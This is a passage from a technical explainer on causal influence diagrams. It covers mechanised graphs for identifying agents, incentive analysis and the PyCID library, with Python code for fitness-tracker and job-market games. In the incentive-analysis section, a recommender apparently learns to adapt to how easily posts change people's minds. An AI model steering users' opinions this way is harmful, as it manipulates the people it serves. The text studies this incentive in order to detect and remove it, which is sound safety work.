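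To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter cuts a variable off from its effects. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position was only a means to an end. Finding cheese has no further effects in the diagram, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse continues to adapt to where the cheese is. Kenton and colleagues call the arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's rule a **terminal** arrow. To count as terminal, the arrow must also disappear when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, since the mouse would then have no reason to adapt.

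### Converting between the two graphs

The method has three algorithms. One finds the mechanised graph by holding all but two variables fixed and checking whether changing one of the two changes the other. It then uses the cutting test to identify terminal arrows.

Another algorithm turns this into a game graph, which is an ordinary diagram with labelled decisions and utilities. If a terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, then V is a decision and W is a utility. Nodes connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, the algorithm correctly labels the choice as a decision, the cheese as a utility and the position as a chance node.

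The last algorithm converts the game graph into the mechanised graph. It adds a mechanism for each node and uses s-reachability to draw the arrows into the decision rules. An arrow is terminal if it comes from one of the agent's utilities and a directed path leads from the decision to that utility without passing through another of the agent's utilities.

The method provably recovers the right game graph under five assumptions:

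- Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, connected by directed paths, and no such connection joins different agents.
- Agents play a subgame perfect equilibrium after every intervention on the mechanisms.
- They break ties in a fixed order, so they never change their rule for no reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
- The experimenter can make any node depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

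Converting a game graph that meets these assumptions to a mechanised graph and back always returns the original. Converting a mechanised graph to a game graph and back does so only if every mechanism with an incoming arrow also has an incoming *terminal* arrow, because a game graph can't represent other dependencies between mechanisms.

The last assumption is hard to meet in practice. Small changes may not reveal an agent, since the mouse would go right whether the cheese was there 90% or 60% of the time. The agents must also have a chance to learn about each change, which can mean retraining a trained system every time. Kenton and colleagues expect the method to be most useful where experiments are easy to run, such as in software simulations, or as a thought experiment for checking a diagram.

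The first assumption excludes some important cases, such as assistance games, in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences without knowing them. The robot and human share a utility node, so the algorithm treats them as one agent. The method also fails if one agent's decision affects another agent's utility but not its own. That agent can then benefit from its decision rule only through the other's reaction to it, and the algorithm mislabels its decision and utility nodes as chance nodes.

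The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position becomes the utility, because nothing in the model shows that the mouse wants to be there to get something else.

### Consequences for incentive analysis

Mislabelling the agents in a diagram can hide an incentive. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, a critic, whose objective is accuracy, estimates the reward for each possible action, and an actor picks the action with the highest estimate. Paul Christiano pointed out that one could reasonably draw this system with the critic as the only agent. Under the single-agent theory, that diagram has no instrumental control incentive on the state of the world or the reward, even though the system as a whole is clearly trying to influence both.

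The algorithms of Kenton and colleagues identify two agents, the actor and the critic, so the single-agent theory doesn't apply. A coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent does show the incentives. No equivalent theory exists yet for the two-agent version. Such a theory would have to capture what the actor and critic achieve jointly.

Mechanised graphs also reveal a problem with single-agent diagrams. Rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks can fail if the prediction model learns from past users, because the reward then depends on how people's opinions respond to posts. The mechanised graph shows this dependence as an arrow from the mechanism of the user's later opinion to the mechanism of the reward. Another arrow runs from the reward's mechanism to the recommender's decision rule, so the recommender will adapt to how easily posts change people's minds.

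The ordinary diagram is the same whether or not the prediction model learns in this way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only if no arrows lead into the mechanisms of the non-decision nodes.

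## The definition in software: PyCID

The examples so far are small enough to solve by hand. PyCID, a free Python library, can solve larger ones. Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *PyCID*, a SciPy conference paper. The library builds on NetworkX, which handles graphs, and pgmpy, a toolkit for Bayesian networks that Ankan and Textor describe in *pgmpy*.

### How the definition maps to the code

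| Part of the definition | In PyCID |
|---|---|
| Causal Bayesian network | The class `CausalBayesianNetwork` |
| Causal influence diagram | The class `CID`, with a list of arrows, a list of decisions and a list of utilities |
| Causal game | The class `MACID`, which lists decisions and utilities separately for each agent |
| Chance node | Any node that is in neither list |
| Possible values of a decision | A plain list, such as `D=[-1, 1]` |
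| Probability table of any other node | A distribution, or a function of the node's parents |
| Policy | A probability table for each decision, which the user adds later |
| Hard intervention | The `intervention` argument of a query |

In 2019 Everitt and colleagues defined the graph and the model as separate objects, but PyCID uses one class for both. A new `CID` object is only a graph, and it becomes a model when the user calls `add_cpds` to attach the tables. The graphical tests for incentives work without any tables.

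PyCID cannot check whether the arrows are causal. Hammond and colleagues point out that a multi-agent influence diagram and a causal game look identical in code. If the arrows represent only associations, the user has to remember not to call the methods that involve interventions.

### The fitness tracker in code

The code below builds the simpler version of the fitness tracker, with high as 1 and low as −1. It gives the tracker's errors their own node, N, which equals 1 for the 20% of readings that are wrong and 0 for the rest. The reading is activity multiplied by 1 − 2N, which flips the sign exactly when there is an error.

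```python
import pycid

tracker = pycid.CID(
    [
        ("A", "S"),   # activity -> step count
        ("N", "S"),   # tracker error -> step count
        ("S", "C"),   # information link
        ("A", "F"),   # activity -> fitness
        ("C", "F"),   # recommendation -> fitness
    ],
    decisions=["C"],
    utilities=["F"],
)

tracker.add_cpds(
    A=pycid.discrete_uniform([-1, 1]),
    N=pycid.bernoulli(0.2),
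    S=lambda A, N: A * (1 - 2 * N),
    C=[-1, 1],                      # options, but no probabilities
    F=lambda A, C: int(A == C),
)

policy = tracker.solve()
tracker.add_cpds(*policy.values())  # fill in the policy
tracker.expected_utility({})        # 0.8
```

The comments give the values that follow from the definition, ignoring rounding. The optimal policy is again to copy the step count.

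Evidence and interventions go into different arguments:

```python
tracker.expected_utility({"S": 1})                    # 0.8
tracker.expected_utility({}, intervention={"S": 1})   # 0.5
```

The first line calculates how well the system does for users with high step counts. The second covers the earlier case of the shaken trackers. PyCID also has the methods `query` and `expected_value` for questions about other variables.

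The `intervention` argument leaves the policy alone, so it represents a post-policy intervention. For a pre-policy one, the user has to change the model and solve it again. Take the bug that swaps the readings on 60% of trackers, which raises the total error rate to 56%:

```python
tracker.add_cpds(N=pycid.bernoulli(0.56))
tracker.expected_utility({})          # 0.44: the old policy

tracker.add_cpds(C=[-1, 1])           # remove the old policy
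tracker.add_cpds(*tracker.solve().values())
tracker.expected_utility({})          # 0.56: the new policy
```

### Testing for incentives

PyCID has one function for each of the four graphical criteria. With the correct implementation of the theorems, they should return these nodes for the fitness tracker:

| Call | Concept | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| `pycid.admits_voi_list(tracker, "C")` | Value of information | A, N, S |
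| `pycid.admits_ri_list(tracker, "C")` | Response incentive | A, N, S |
| `pycid.admits_voc_list(tracker)` | Value of control | A, N, S, F |
| `pycid.admits_ici_list(tracker, "C")` | Instrumental control incentive | C, F |

N appears in the first row for the same reason as the firmware version did earlier.

The last row includes the decision itself, because every path from C to fitness starts at C. The utility node is there for a similar reason. Neither is a warning sign, so the nodes that matter are the ones in between. For their version of the content recommender, Fox and colleagues get the post, the clicks and the user's influenced opinion. Only the influenced opinion is worrying, and it drops off the list when they change the reward to *predicted* clicks.

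These functions test what a graph admits. To measure an observation's value in a particular model, the user can add an information link, such as `("A", "C")` for activity, and solve the model again. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid*, a copy of the project's release notes, the developers have also added functions that calculate the value of information and the value of control directly.

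### Testing for sufficient recall

To test for sufficient recall, the user can draw the relevance graph with `RelevanceGraph` and look for cycles, or test one pair of decisions at a time. The code below does both for the earlier coordination example, without the link between the decisions:

```python
pair = pycid.MACID(
    [("D1", "U"), ("D2", "U")],
    agent_decisions={1: ["D1", "D2"]},
    agent_utilities={1: ["U"]},
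)

pair.is_r_reachable("D1", "D2")     # True
pair.is_r_reachable("D2", "D1")     # True
pycid.RelevanceGraph(pair).draw()
```

Both calls return `True`, so there is a cycle. If the user adds the link `("D1", "D2")`, one of the calls returns `False`.

The library can also generate random diagrams with a given number of nodes and density of arrows. If the user requires every agent to have sufficient recall, it discards diagrams that don't qualify and tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts. Fox and colleagues suggest using random diagrams to look for counterexamples to a conjecture or to estimate what is typical. For example, someone could attach random tables to diagrams that admit value of information and count how many of the models actually have it. This would directly test the claim that graphs rarely overestimate incentives, although the result would depend on how the tables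 were generated.

### Solving games

Hammond and colleagues include code for the job-market game in their appendix, but it uses older syntax. In the current syntax, it looks like this:

```python
job_market = pycid.MACID(
    [
        ("T", "D1"), ("D1", "D2"),               # information links
        ("T", "U1"), ("D1", "U1"), ("D2", "U1"),
        ("T", "U2"), ("D2", "U2"),
    ],
    agent_decisions={1: ["D1"], 2: ["D2"]},
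    agent_utilities={1: ["U1"], 2: ["U2"]},
)

firm_payoff = {
    ("hard", "hire"): 3, ("hard", "reject"): -1,
    ("lazy", "hire"): -2, ("lazy", "reject"): 0,
}

job_market.add_cpds(
    T=pycid.discrete_uniform(["hard", "lazy"]),
    D1=["go", "stay"],
    D2=["hire", "reject"],
    U1=lambda T, D1, D2: 5 * (D2 == "hire")
        - (D1 == "go") * (1 if T == "hard" else 2),
    U2=lambda T, D2: firm_payoff[T, D2],
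)

job_market.get_ne(solver="enumpure")
```

The `enumpure` solver finds only Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises, and this game has three. In two of them, nobody goes to university and the firm hires all non-graduates; they differ in the firm's rule for graduates. In the third, everybody goes and the firm hires only graduates. The solver misses the equilibrium where some hard-working people attend, because it requires both sides to randomise.

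PyCID can also compute equilibria in which agents randomise. The appendix describes an older method, which converts a two-agent game into a payoff table and passes it to the Nashpy library. Version 0.8 added a method that works for any number of agents and uses pygambit, the Python interface to the Gambit game theory software.

Even with randomisation, PyCID cannot list every equilibrium of the job-market game, because there are infinitely many. If a causal question has a range of answers, the user has to work out whether the listed equilibria include both ends of that range.

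For subgame perfect equilibria, the method is `get_spe`. Fox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two self-driving taxis, which choose in turn whether to wait outside an expensive hotel or a cheap one. The payoffs are:

| First taxi's choice | Second taxi's choice | First taxi's payoff | Second taxi's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | Expensive | 2 | 2 |
| Expensive | Cheap | 5 | 3 |
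| Cheap | Expensive | 3 | 5 |
| Cheap | Cheap | 1 | 1 |

There are three pure Nash equilibria. In one, the second taxi goes to the expensive hotel whatever the first one does, so the first taxi does best by going to the cheap one. But if the first taxi did go to the expensive hotel, the second would get 2 by following it and 3 by going to the cheap one, so its threat isn't credible. In the only pure subgame perfect equilibrium, the second taxi always picks the hotel the first didn't, so the first picks the expensive one.

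PyCID finds these equilibria by working backwards through the parts of the game that it can solve independently. It adapts an algorithm by Koller and Milch, which finds one equilibrium, to find all the pure ones.

Splitting a game up like this can save a lot of time. Hammond and colleagues tested it on a game where every agent places a coin heads or tails up. The first agent wins only if all the coins show heads, and the others play in pairs, with one of each pair trying to match the other. The diagram shows that each pair's game is independent of the rest, but a game tree doesn't show this because it has to put the simultaneous moves in some order. With nine agents, finding an equilibrium took about a thousand times longer with the tree. The game was favourable to the diagram because they designed it to have as many independent parts as possible. They acknowledge that the times would be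 similar for a game with no such parts.

### What PyCID leaves out

PyCID covers association and intervention, the top two rows of the earlier grid of models, but not counterfactuals. It can therefore calculate the value of information and the value of control, which need only probability tables, but it can only test whether a graph admits response incentives and instrumental control incentives. In 2021, Fox and colleagues listed structural causal models and numerical measures of these two incentives as future extensions. Requests for both were still open in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / causalincentives/pycid issues and pull requests*, a list from around mid-2024.

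A user can work around this by drawing the noise as a node, as in the fitness tracker, and adding a second copy of any variable that the counterfactual changes. In the flip model of the recommender, the opinion after an apolitical post would equal the noise. The user can add a node for this alternative opinion and another for the clicks it would produce alongside the political post. The expected value of the added clicks node is 0.1, which matches the nested counterfactual. But every new counterfactual needs its own copies. The user also has to choose the functions, so Dawid's objection still applies.

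The documentation for the current version doesn't mention mechanised graphs either. The relevance graph shows which decision rules depend on each other, but the user can't specify a rationality relation or draw arrows into the mechanism of a chance node. PyCID would therefore miss the problem with a recommender whose prediction model learns from past users, unless the modeller noticed it first.

The incentive functions also cover less than the theory does. On its *PyCID* page, the Causal Incentives project describes them as methods for diagrams with a single decision, although van Merwijk and colleagues published their theorem for several decisions in 2022. A request to extend the value of information test to games was still open in the 2024 list.

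### Releases and maintenance

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1.0 | March 2021 | First release |
| 0.2.8 | July 2021 | Requires an old version of pgmpy, because newer ones caused bugs |
| 0.7.0 | December 2021 | Function arguments must match the case of node names |
| 0.8.0 | September 2022 | Equilibria with randomisation for any number of agents |
| 0.8.1 | October 2022 | Faster conversion to game trees for `get_spe` |
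| 0.8.2 | September 2023 | Minor fixes to type annotations |

Versions 0.7 and 0.8 both broke existing code. Before 0.7, a function of node `S` had to take an argument named `s`. Version 0.8 removed `get_all_pure_ne`, `get_all_pure_ne_in_sg` and `get_all_pure_spe`. Their replacements are `get_ne`, `get_ne_in_sg` and `get_spe`, with `enumpure` as the solver.

As a result, much of the code in the published papers no longer works as printed. The 2021 paper uses both the lower-case arguments and the old equilibrium methods. The appendix to Hammond and colleagues' 2023 paper also uses lower-case arguments, and it has `MAID` instead of `MACID` as the name of the multi-agent class.

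Development seems to have stopped. As of August 2025, Ecosyste.ms showed no code changes since the day of the 0.8.2 release and no proposed changes in the past year. The developers haven't archived the project, but they still label it as alpha software. Open issues listed in 2024 include a failed installation, a game with perfect recall for which PyCID doesn't compute an equilibrium, and a random generator that sometimes never finishes. Users will probably have to fix some problems themselves, and it would help to check the library's answers on a small example first.

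### Comparison with pyAgrum

PyAgrum is a larger Python library for graphical models. In PyAgrum's *Influence Diagram and LIMIDS*, the developers explain that one class represents both ordinary influence diagrams and limited memory ones. The user chooses between them when solving the diagram, by adding a "no forgetting" assumption or leaving it out. By chance, the example in the documentation has the same graph as the original fitness tracker:

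```python
import pyagrum as gum
diagram = gum.fastID("A->C->*D->$U;A->$U")
```

The star marks a decision and the dollar sign marks a utility. PyAgrum can find the optimal decisions and the maximum expected utility, but its listed methods for influence diagrams don't include interventions or tests for incentives. Causal questions have a separate module, whose example uses a Bayesian network with no decisions. PyAgrum's influence diagrams are therefore closer to the older tool for decision-makers than to the causal definition. They could be used to calculate the tracker's score of 0.8, but not to test whether the system has an incentive to control something.
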